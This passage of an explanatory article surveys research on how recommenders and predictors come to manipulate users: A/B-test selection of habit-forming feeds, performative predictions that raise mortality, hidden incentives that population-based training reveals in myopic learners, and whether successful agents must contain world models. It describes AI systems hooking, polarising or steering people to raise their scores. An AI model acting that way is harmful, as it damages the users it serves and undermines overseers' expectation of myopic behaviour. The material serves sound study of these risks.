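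Hubinger objected that a network that pursues its goal through every available channel may be simpler to represent than one that ignores some of them, and that training tends to favour simple solutions. Demski accepted that this could produce manipulators in practice, but argued that they would eventually lose out if training really did penalise manipulation. Companies deploy networks after a limited amount of training, so this argument doesn't rule out manipulators among deployed networks.

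Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a different explanation of the same effect. Supervised learning treats each example as an independent draw, so it cannot represent one answer changing the next question. Demski at first agreed, then decided that independence was not essential. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs hypotheses by their simplicity and past accuracy, does not assume independence. But a hypothesis that sacrifices accuracy to make later data easier to predict would lose weight to hypotheses that predict the later data equally well without the sacrifice, until it had too little weight to affect the predictions.

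### Selection by A/B test

An A/B test assigns users at random to different versions of a system, and the company keeps the version with the better results. Nobody has to work out which part of a version led to the clicks, because the test compares totals. The table shows the expected clicks per user for the two fixed policies, assuming that every user in the toy model is neutral on the first day.

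| Length of test | Always calm | Always sensational |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 days | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 4 days | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 7 days | 3.50 | 4.32 |
| 30 days | 15.0 | 24.5 |

The calm version wins tests of up to three days, and the sensational one wins tests of four days or more. The engineers may never have thought about habits when they chose the test's length. At three days, they would need about 15,000 users in each group for the gap between the versions to reach twice its standard error, so either version could easily win a smaller test. At 30 days, ten users in each group would be plenty.

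Repeated selection can make a rare variant common. Suppose 1% of a company's variants are sensational and the rest are calm. After each 30-day round on new neutral users, the company copies the variants in proportion to the clicks they earned. The ratio of sensational to calm variants grows by a factor of 24.5/15, or about 1.63, each round. Sensational variants become the majority in the tenth round, at about 58%, and make up over 99% after twenty rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, report that population-based training, an automated loop of this kind, can bring out behaviour that ordinary training leaves hidden.

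The outcome depends on whether each variant keeps its own users. A third variant might show calm items to neutral users and sensational items to hooked ones. If it keeps its own users, who all start out neutral, it never hooks anyone, so it gets 15 clicks in 30 days and loses to the sensational variant. If the company instead reshuffles users among the variants every day and credits each day's clicks to whichever variant served them, the third variant gets 0.1 more clicks a day than the sensational one from every neutral user and the same 0.9 from every hooked user, including those the sensational variant hooked. It then wins by free-riding, as the other parts of the network do in Demski's argument.

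Selection among whole systems rewards influence only if the benefits of changing users go mostly to the system that changed them. Tests of user retention usually meet this condition, because each person has to stay with one version for the company to tell which version makes people come back. One commenter on *Partial Agency* argued that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and alter the best performers in a population, would tend to favour manipulation, but later withdrew the argument.

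### How a predictor can come to influence outcomes

Demski's argument is about how one answer affects later questions. A prediction can also affect the event it predicts, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, they get the care and most survive, so training lowers the prediction. Once it drops below 70%, the care stops and most of them die, so training raises it again. Gradient descent therefore never converges. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which is as close as the model can get to 90% without triggering the care, and it also produces the highest possible mortality.

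Hudson lists four pathways by which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions:

- The model searches among possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because engineers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
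- The model learns only from historical data, then generalises to a setting where it can influence the outcome.
- Developers produce powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

The search pathway is deliberate steering, since the model has to predict how each possible prediction would change the outcome. Competition doesn't require this foresight. Suppose several hospitals each buy a model that gives these patients a constant risk score, and compare the models by mean squared error. A model that always predicts 70% has an error of 0.13. One that always predicts 90% triggers the care and has an error of 0.65, and one that always predicts 20% has an error of 0.58. The hospitals would all switch to the 70% model, which leads to the most deaths, although no model or buyer planned this. The last pathway is broad enough that whether it involves planning depends on the process.

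Influence that arises through generalisation is harder to classify. Predictions can't change historical records, so a model trained on those records gets no reward for influencing anyone. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* specifies that the deployed model knows it can influence the outcome, while the 2025 version requires only that it can. A model that knows this and uses it is steering deliberately. If it only carries over a habit that was harmless in training, its influence is incidental. Selected-for influence can also generalise if training rewards a system for changing some people and it then changes others in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their trained recommender on kinds of reader that were absent from its training, and it went through the same phases of testing, polarising and satisfying them. It could do this because its policy depended only on click counts,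 which new readers also produce.

How training handles a prediction's effect on the world also matters. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that for every scoring rule that rewards honesty when predictions have no influence, there are cases where the best-scoring prediction is no longer accurate once made, even though another prediction would remain accurate. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson analyse training that ignores this influence and find that it leads towards predictions that remain accurate once made. These results support Demski's broad distinction, though a prediction can remain accurate because it made itself come true.

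Hudson also ran experiments in which a simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions using a model's predictions of their outcomes. Hudson deliberately included the effect of the predictions on the choice in training. The models became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision-maker took, partly by steering the choice towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. After an initial improvement, their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. The experiments show what happens when training rewards influence, but not how often this would arise through the four pathways, where nobody includes that effect on purpose.

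### Influence that no reward explains

A myopic learner can hook people without any reward for doing so. Suppose it can tell whether a toy user is neutral or hooked, and on 90% of days it shows the item that user is more likely to click. On the other 10% it tries the other item, to keep its estimates up to date. Each day a neutral user therefore has a 10% chance of seeing a sensational item and, if so, a 20% chance of getting hooked, which makes 2% in all. A hooked user has the same 2% chance of recovering. The expected share of hooked users after t days is

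0.5 × (1 − 0.96^t)

This comes to about 35% after 30 days and approaches half in the long run. Experimenting less often only slows the process, unless the learner stops experimenting altogether. Clicks rise from 0.49 per user per day to about 0.67, but the learner never attributes the increase to the experiments that caused it. It would have learned the same policy if sensational items hooked nobody, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, it does not exploit its users.

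Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found incidental influence of this kind in a larger simulation. Each time a recommender showed the user an item, the user's interest in it shifted slightly, in a direction that depended on whether they clicked. The simulation compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Interests drifted towards extremes under all five, but only slowly under the one that picked items at random. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly, but nothing about how they would change, caused faster drift than two standard algorithms that learned from clicks. Drift was fastest under a recommender that chose the items in which the user's interest would change most quickly, and this strategy also maximised long-term clicks.

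In that simulation, a recommender could influence users without information about how they change, though having that information made its influence stronger. Better prediction of current interests didn't always increase influence. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender with perfect information about current interests, drift sped up because it then showed items that shifted interests faster than its usual choices. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. Steadily adding new items to the pool also slowed it, especially when combined with continued random exploration.

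These results depend on how the simulated user changes. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a user's interest in an item drifts without limit if the recommender keeps showing it, but those conditions exclude people whose interest settles at some level. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe real interests directly and that they treat users and items as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises the independence assumption as inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which uses one person's behaviour to choose items for another.

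Incidental influence can also become selected-for when someone compares whole learners. Over 30 days, the myopic learner that experiments 10% of the time gets about 16.9 clicks from each toy user who starts out neutral. Without experiments, it gets 15. If sensational items hooked nobody, experimenting would lower the total to 14.7. A 30-day A/B test would therefore favor the learner that experiments, because its experiments hook people.

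## Short-horizon learners inside a longer selection loop

The 30-day A/B test that favours the experimenting learner is an example of an *outer loop*, a slower process that keeps or discards whole learners based on their results. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike ran the founding experiments on how such a loop affects the learners inside it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, they added an outer loop to learners that behaved myopically, without changing the reward. Many of the learners then began to give up immediate reward for later reward.

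### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Distributional shift* is a change in the kind of data a learner receives. It is *auto-induced* when the learner's own behaviour causes it. A news recommender can cause it by changing what a given reader clicks on. It can also change who visits, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing the collisions it predicts.

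Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

If some readers are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. Myopic training hides this incentive because it doesn't connect today's recommendation with tomorrow's audience. An outer loop that compares recommenders by their accuracy may reveal it, but a recommender may still not pursue it if learning which articles repel which readers is too hard. So whether an incentive is revealed depends on which results training credits to a behaviour, while a learner's predictive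 ability matters more to whether it can pursue the incentive.

Hidden incentives are hard to detect because a learner that leaves users alone may only lack the ability to influence them. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" simple enough that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should pursue it.

### Two tests of myopia

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round and aims to minimise the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected error. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for one of them has a total error of about 1.25 per round, compared with 2 for a learner that always guesses zero.

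Gradient descent doesn't find this strategy. Each update compares the guess with a number that averages zero, which moves the guess back towards zero. The reduction in loss from the other number comes a round later and doesn't depend on the guess made in that round, so it doesn't move the guess away from zero.

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this test, the learner plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

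| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating would be worthwhile for any learner with a discount factor above 0.5, but Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.

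The basic learner in this test used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The learner's previous action is already fixed when it chooses, so defecting always earns the extra 0.5, and training pushes it towards defection. Without an outer loop, these learners almost never failed either test.

### Why selection rewards cooperation

The main outer loop was *population-based training*, which works as follows:

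1. Train many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for a set number of steps called the interval.
2. Rank the learners by performance. In the unit tests, the ranking used only the last step of the interval.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned.
4. Randomly vary settings such as the learning rate, then repeat.

Learners trained this way often failed both tests. Failure was more common with shorter intervals between rounds of copying, which give the inner learner fewer steps to drift back towards defection. It was also more common with larger populations, of up to 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate unusually often, which the outer loop can then copy.

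An outer loop that judges learners after many steps can reward choices whose benefits came later. But this doesn't explain why learners failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and so is probably receiving the benefit. A learner that cooperates with constant probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, which is −0.05 at 90% cooperation and −0.45 at 10%. A ranking by one step's reward will therefore usually put the more cooperative learner ahead, even though defecting would have earned it more on that step.

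They illustrate this with five learners that don't learn between rounds of copying. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defection. The table applies their rules until cooperation returns, with ties broken arbitrarily.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 replaces learner 2 |
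| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 replaces learner 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 2 |

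From step 7 on, every learner cooperates and earns 0. Defection spreads only while defectors can still exploit earlier cooperation. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, so the outer loop immediately replaces it. Selection can therefore favor cooperation only if some cooperators are already established, and learners that start with random policies can supply them.

To isolate the effect of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over each interval. These learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. So the failure doesn't require any special feature of population-based training, as long as the outer loop is powerful enough and adds up rewards over time.

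### Cooperation without an outer loop

The correlation alone can also cause failure. Krueger and colleagues had a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 play the prisoner's dilemma with no outer loop. It tracked the average reward that followed each action, usually chose the action with the higher average, and explored at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated on 80 to 90% of steps.

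If past cooperation were equally common before both actions, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. During a cooperative spell, its random defections earn 0.5 each, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and soon returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed near −0.07. By the formula (p − 1)/2, this means the learner cooperated on about 86% of steps, which agrees with the observed range.

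This learner improves its own future because it mistakenly credits its current cooperation with a reward that its earlier cooperation produced. If it estimated the immediate effect of each action correctly, it would defect instead of acting far-sightedly, and it would end up worse off.

The result also counters an argument in the LessWrong post *non myopia stories* that learners can be expected to be myopic by default, partly because nobody had shown non-myopic behavior without an outer loop that itself learns. A commenter cited this Q-learner as a counterexample.

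The result is fragile, though. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row, and set its previous action to cooperation. It then learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, whereas without such a start it always learned to defect. The pattern persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they did not prove that it is permanent.

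*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the two averages never separate. It studies problems in which rewards depend on a learner's policy as well as its action. One is a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor fills a box with money only for people it expects to leave a smaller sure prize behind. Multiplying the rewards in Krueger and colleagues' table by ten and adding ten gives exactly the payoffs in this version. In Krueger and colleagues' setup, however, the learner's previous action decides which row applies, rather than a prediction of its policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner whose exploration dies out and whose estimates become accurate can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. Constant cooperation fails this condition because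 defecting would always earn more. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a learner that keeps exploring 10% of the time, but it fits the constant switching in the cooperative runs.

Economists have found the same pattern in simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) let two Q-learners decide repeatedly whether to invest in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g before they split it equally. Their estimates for investing and not investing became tied, and both invested most of the time although neither remembered the other's moves. For a continuous-time approximation in which both learners start with the same estimates, they prove that this cooperation can survive only if the exploration rate is below

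1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Krueger and colleagues' game has the same proportions as this one when g is 4/3, so the limit is about 29%, well above their 10%. The same analysis implies cooperation on about 89% of steps. Below the limit, the outcome still depends on the starting estimates, which would explain why the Q-learner needed a special start. The limit doesn't depend on the discount factor.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, give more reason to doubt that such cooperation lasts. They prove that in a class of competitive games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners without memory eventually stop cooperating if they keep exploring at a low enough rate. This can take extremely long when the discount factor is high, but they note that other simulations have failed to sustain cooperation when the discount factor is low. Krueger and colleagues' learner had a discount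 factor of zero, so its cooperation may be temporary, although it averages its past rewards differently from the learners in the proof.

### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests contain no users. To study something closer to a real feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article they will click and puts that type at the top. The reader then becomes more interested in that type of article. Readers of the same type also become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the article interests them. These rules guarantee some drift, so the experiment tests only whether selection adds to it.

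The experiment trained 20 recommenders at a time and ranked them by accuracy every 10 steps. Each of the 20 trials had a matching trial that used the same random seed but allowed no copying between recommenders. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Typically, one type of reader took over the audience within a few hundred steps. The pattern held as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than readers' interests.

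More accurate recommenders might cause more drift with or without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. The recommenders under selection caused more drift than the others only when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that. Krueger and colleagues take this to suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

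The accuracy in this finding is accuracy at predicting the next click, so the finding is not clear support for the view that influence requires a good user model. None of the recommenders, whether it scores 40% or 80%, predicts how readers will change. Click accuracy probably matters because without it a recommender's score doesn't rise when readers change. A recommender that guesses at random among ten types of article is right 10% of the time, however narrow its readers' interests become, so selection doesn't favour it for narrowing them. A recommender that can tell what each reader prefers scores higher when those preferences become stronger, so selection can favour it for strengthening them even though it doesn't predict that effect.

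Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy doesn't cleanly separate accuracy from drift, because readers with narrow interests are easier to predict, and so accuracy is partly a result of drift. Recommenders under selection also reach any given accuracy sooner, when their readers have had less time to change, which may be why they caused less drift below 60% accuracy. The 60% threshold comes from one artificial setting, and there is no reason to expect it to hold on a real platform.

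Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objectives in the same simulation. They left the networks' own training unchanged and altered only the score the outer loop used to rank them. Drift fell, which supports the claim that the outer loop had caused part of the drift. They attribute much of the remaining drift to accuracy itself, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

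### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no model of users. In *context swapping*, the learners rotate through the copies of the environment after every step. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop next ranks the learners.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates now loses 0.5 in reward and leaves a benefit of 1 to the next learner in that copy. The outer loop ranks learners against each other, so helping a competitor hurts a learner's own ranking, and selection works against cooperation. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, in which up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. Swapping also stopped Q-learners from becoming mostly cooperative,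 because a learner's previous action no longer determined its own next reward.

Swapping didn't work in the news simulation. The copies start with identical readers but diverge, so a recommendation that suits one audience may be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and had no significant effect on drift when there was. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, swapping reduced drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But practice on varied audiences eventually made them more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. Farquhar and colleagues add that learners return to the same copies after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

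### How closely this resembles commercial A/B testing

In a commercial retention test, each user stays with one version throughout, which context swapping prevents. The test also adds up behaviour over weeks. In this respect it is closer to the REINFORCE outer loop, which summed rewards over the interval, than to population-based training that looks only at the last step.

Influencing a user can be the best policy even over a fairly short horizon. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first attempt because he dislikes the material, then gains 100 on each later one because he now wants it. Influencing him is therefore the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. They consider most deployed recommenders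 myopic, but point out that retraining them on long-term metrics lengthens their effective horizon.

Commercial selection is much slower, however. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation had 200 rounds of selection, with copying every 10 steps over 2,000 steps. A company running one month-long test at a time would need almost 17 years to complete that many rounds. It would also usually compare far fewer versions than the hundreds of learners that made failure common in the unit tests. But a large platform can give each version enough users to detect small differences reliably, whereas the unit tests ranked learners on a single noisy step.

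The outcome also depends on what the winner passes on. Population-based training copies everything a learner has learned, which Krueger and colleagues identify as a source of its power. A company that chooses between two trained models does the same, but one that chooses only between two page layouts or learning rates selects learned behaviour much less directly.

Shared training data would weaken the link further. If all versions learn from one log of clicks, each learns from users whom the others have changed, and a version that makes its users habitual visitors also improves the other versions' data. But that version still gets credit for its own users' visits during the test, so sharing the log would not remove the incentive as fully as context swapping did in the prisoner's dilemma.

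## Whether success proves that a system has a model

The Q-learning recommender that polarised its simulated readers had no estimate of how articles change people, and neither does an A/B test that keeps a habit-forming feed. One line of argument holds that systems like these must contain a model anyway, even if nobody built one into them. Applied to users, the argument has three premises:

1. A system that exploits users reliably changes them in ways that raise its score.
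2. Nothing can reliably change its environment unless its behaviour contains an accurate model of how the environment responds.
3. A system whose behaviour contains such a model uses it to choose actions.

If all of these claims are true, selected-for influence is deliberate steering that nobody has noticed. Exploiters succeed more or less by definition, so the dispute is about whether success requires a model and whether a system that contains a model must be using it.

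### The good regulator theorem

People who think success requires a model often cite a theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A *regulator* is anything that responds to a system in order to control an outcome, as a control tower responds to the traffic around an airport. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the *entropy* of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely outcomes are spread, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

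Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the action with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can remove all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

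This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider those needlessly complex. The bigger problem is that the rule can assign the same action to every state. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that this notion of a model is far too permissive. If the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole from any angle, a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's position only because a constant function still counts as a function. A feed that shows everyone sensational items would count as a model of its users for the same reason. Low entropy in the outcome also doesn't imply high engagement, since a feed that nobody ever clicks has a perfectly constant outcome.

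*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then acted on it, but it need not actually work anything out. Even a regulator that did so would identify only the current state. Applied to users, it could identify who is hooked today without having a model of what hooks people.

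Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a repaired version of the good regulator theorem that needs few assumptions. Whenever an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates in response to what it senses. But the observer supplies part of this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem can't be used to tell a planner from a fixed putter.

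### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves a much stronger result. It counts something as a world model only if the error in its transition probabilities is bounded, so a constant rule no longer qualifies. It also requires the agent to succeed at many goals instead of one.

The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is its *failure rate*. The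 agent is also deterministic, so it always does the same thing given the same goal and history.

Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The toy user meets the conditions on the environment, provided the system can see who is hooked, because calm items eventually free a hooked user. Suppose we want to find out how often a sensational item hooks a neutral user, and all we can do is give the agent goals and watch what it does. We ask it to show a neutral user a sensational item 15 times, using calm items to bring the user back to neutral whenever one hooks them. The agent achieves the goal in either of two ways:

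- It starts by showing a calm item, and the user then gets hooked at most k times in the 15 tries.
- It starts by showing a sensational item, and the user then gets hooked more than k times.

The first item is therefore a bet on how often hooking will happen. If the true chance is 20%, the user gets hooked at most twice with probability 0.40, so for k = 2 a good agent bets on "more than". The user gets hooked at most three times with probability 0.65, so for k = 3 it bets on "at most". We repeat the question for different values of k, find that the agent switches at 3, and estimate the chance as 3/15, or 20%.

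An agent allowed a failure rate of 10% can't switch anywhere else, because at k = 2 the wrong bet succeeds only 66% as often as the right one, and the agent has to succeed at least 90% as often.

Each try takes two sub-goals and the opening bet takes one, so 15 tries make a goal of depth 31. With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the theorem gives

√(0.32 / 27) ≈ 0.11

so the estimate is guaranteed to be within 11 percentage points of the truth. In this case the choices are more informative than the guarantee. An agent with this failure rate could switch at 3 only if the true chance were between about 17% and 25%.

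Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one gives the same 11-point guarantee if it does so on goals up to depth 271. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an event's true chance is 1%, the error can be as large as 2.7 points at depth 31 with a 10% failure rate, so the agent need not distinguish that chance from zero.

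Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model's average error fell from 0.17 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals up to depth 10, to 0.03 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals up to depth 200. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with a learned model, which the method recovered from their choices alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

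### Random choices and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent mostly can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random. If its failure rate is below one half, an agent that randomises must still favour the likelier bet whenever the odds are lopsided enough. The proof stops at one half because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser than the original theorem's. For the same 15 tries and 10% failure rate, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.23, which is roughly twice the original and larger than the 20% chance itself.

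Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. For the toy user, we could have the agent choose between hooking a neutral user on a single try and failing to hook one s times in a row. The first has probability 0.2 and the second 0.8^s, which drops below 0.2 when s reaches 8. If an optimal agent switches to the first goal at s = 8, we can infer that the chance of hooking is between about 19% and 20%.

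*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well on average rather than on every goal, and again allows random choices. It still assumes a stationary environment in which every state can be reached from every other. In Nayebi's summary, a successful agent must represent what its tasks test, but not necessarily anything else. For recommenders, this limit matters more than the looser assumptions, because most recommenders face only one kind of test.

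### What a myopic agent reveals

The bound in Theorem 1 becomes useless at depth 1. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues also prove Theorem 2, which covers an agent that is optimal for every goal of reaching some set of states immediately after its first action. They show that this agent's choices place no limit on the size of any transition probability.

To act optimally, this agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Any pattern of choices is therefore compatible with any value of a given probability, from 0 to 1.

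The agent's choices still reveal how the items rank in their chance of achieving a goal. If the goal is for a neutral user to be hooked tomorrow, the agent shows the sensational item, so sensational items must hook neutral users at least as often as calm ones. A planner could use this ranking to steer people, even though it doesn't determine the probabilities.

We can learn less than this from a click predictor, because it never has the goal of getting a user hooked. The theorem describes an optimal myopic policy, so it doesn't guarantee that myopic training produces harmless behaviour. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, some myopic learners gave up immediate reward once an outer loop selected among them.

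### One goal instead of many

An engagement maximiser's only goal is to collect as many clicks as possible. If an observer knows the toy user's click chances and sees the system choose the always-sensational policy over the always-calm one, the observer learns only that the chance of hooking the user is above the threshold of about 1.6%, so it could be 2% or 90%.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy that is optimal for one reward function reveals about its environment. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. With two states and two actions, this is 2 bits, enough to identify one of the four possible policies.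 The theorem assumes that reward depends only on the state, while the toy user's clicks also depend on the item. But under any reward, a choice among four policies conveys at most 2 bits, which isn't enough to determine four unknown probabilities that can take infinitely many values.

This changes if the system has exactly 30 days and can change course from day to day. It then weighs losing 0.1 clicks today against gaining 0.4 on each remaining day if the user gets hooked. If the true chance of hooking the user is 20%, the best plan is to show neutral users sensational items through day 28 and calm ones on the last two days. It would be worth continuing through day 29 if the chance were above 25%, and better to stop by day 27 if it were below 12.5%. Stopping after day 28 therefore implies a chance between 12.5% and 25%, nearly as narrow a range as the 15 bets gave.

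This happens because a deadline turns one goal into a series of goals, one for each number of days left. Ordinary feeds have no last day, so they don't need to get such a schedule right. The same reasoning suggests that the need for a model depends on how sensitive success is to small differences in the probability, not on the number of goals as such. Suppose an advertising system must promise how many of 15 readers it will turn into daily visitors, and earns money only if it is right. This system has only one business purpose, but it still needs a good estimate of how readers change.

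### Real users do not fit the setting

The theorem also assumes that the probability of each user response stays fixed. Real people get bored, grow older and hear about the same topics elsewhere. If the chance of hooking someone changes over the course of 15 tries, there is no single probability to recover. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change by letting the regulator's model change too, but Theorem 1 does not.

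A system may need more knowledge to cope with change, unless it is regularly retrained. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that any agent that does well across a whole family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. But a company can keep a recommender up to date by retraining it on each day's clicks. The recommender then learns from users' new responses after a change and doesn't have to predict them.

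Real users also can't always return to an earlier state. Someone who has heard a rumour can't unhear it, so nobody can run 15 identical tries on that person. A platform could instead try once on each of 15 new users, which makes the theorem's requirement easier to meet, but only if those users are similar enough to count as being in the same state.

The third mismatch is that platforms record clicks and viewing time but not beliefs or preferences. Cifuentes extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe, but the goals in the proof still refer to the hidden states. In the toy example, the goal would still be to hook a user at most k times, even if the system couldn't tell when it had succeeded. The agent can achieve such a goal by placing the right bet and then showing items at random until it has made enough tries. Cifuentes notes that this strategy requires unlimited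 time, and that the result might fail if delay were penalized. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as engagement does, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

Nayebi's results on hidden states support the same conclusion. Roughly, an agent that bets well on future observations must have a memory that distinguishes histories that lead to clearly different futures. In the toy example, hooked users click sensational items 90% of the time and neutral ones 40%, so a system that has to predict these clicks must keep track of which users are hooked. If nobody tests it on clicks further ahead, it doesn't need to represent how they got hooked.

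### Containing a model and using one

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues say they don't prove that the agent uses this information to plan. In their method, someone other than the agent asks the questions, finds the switch and divides 3 by 15.

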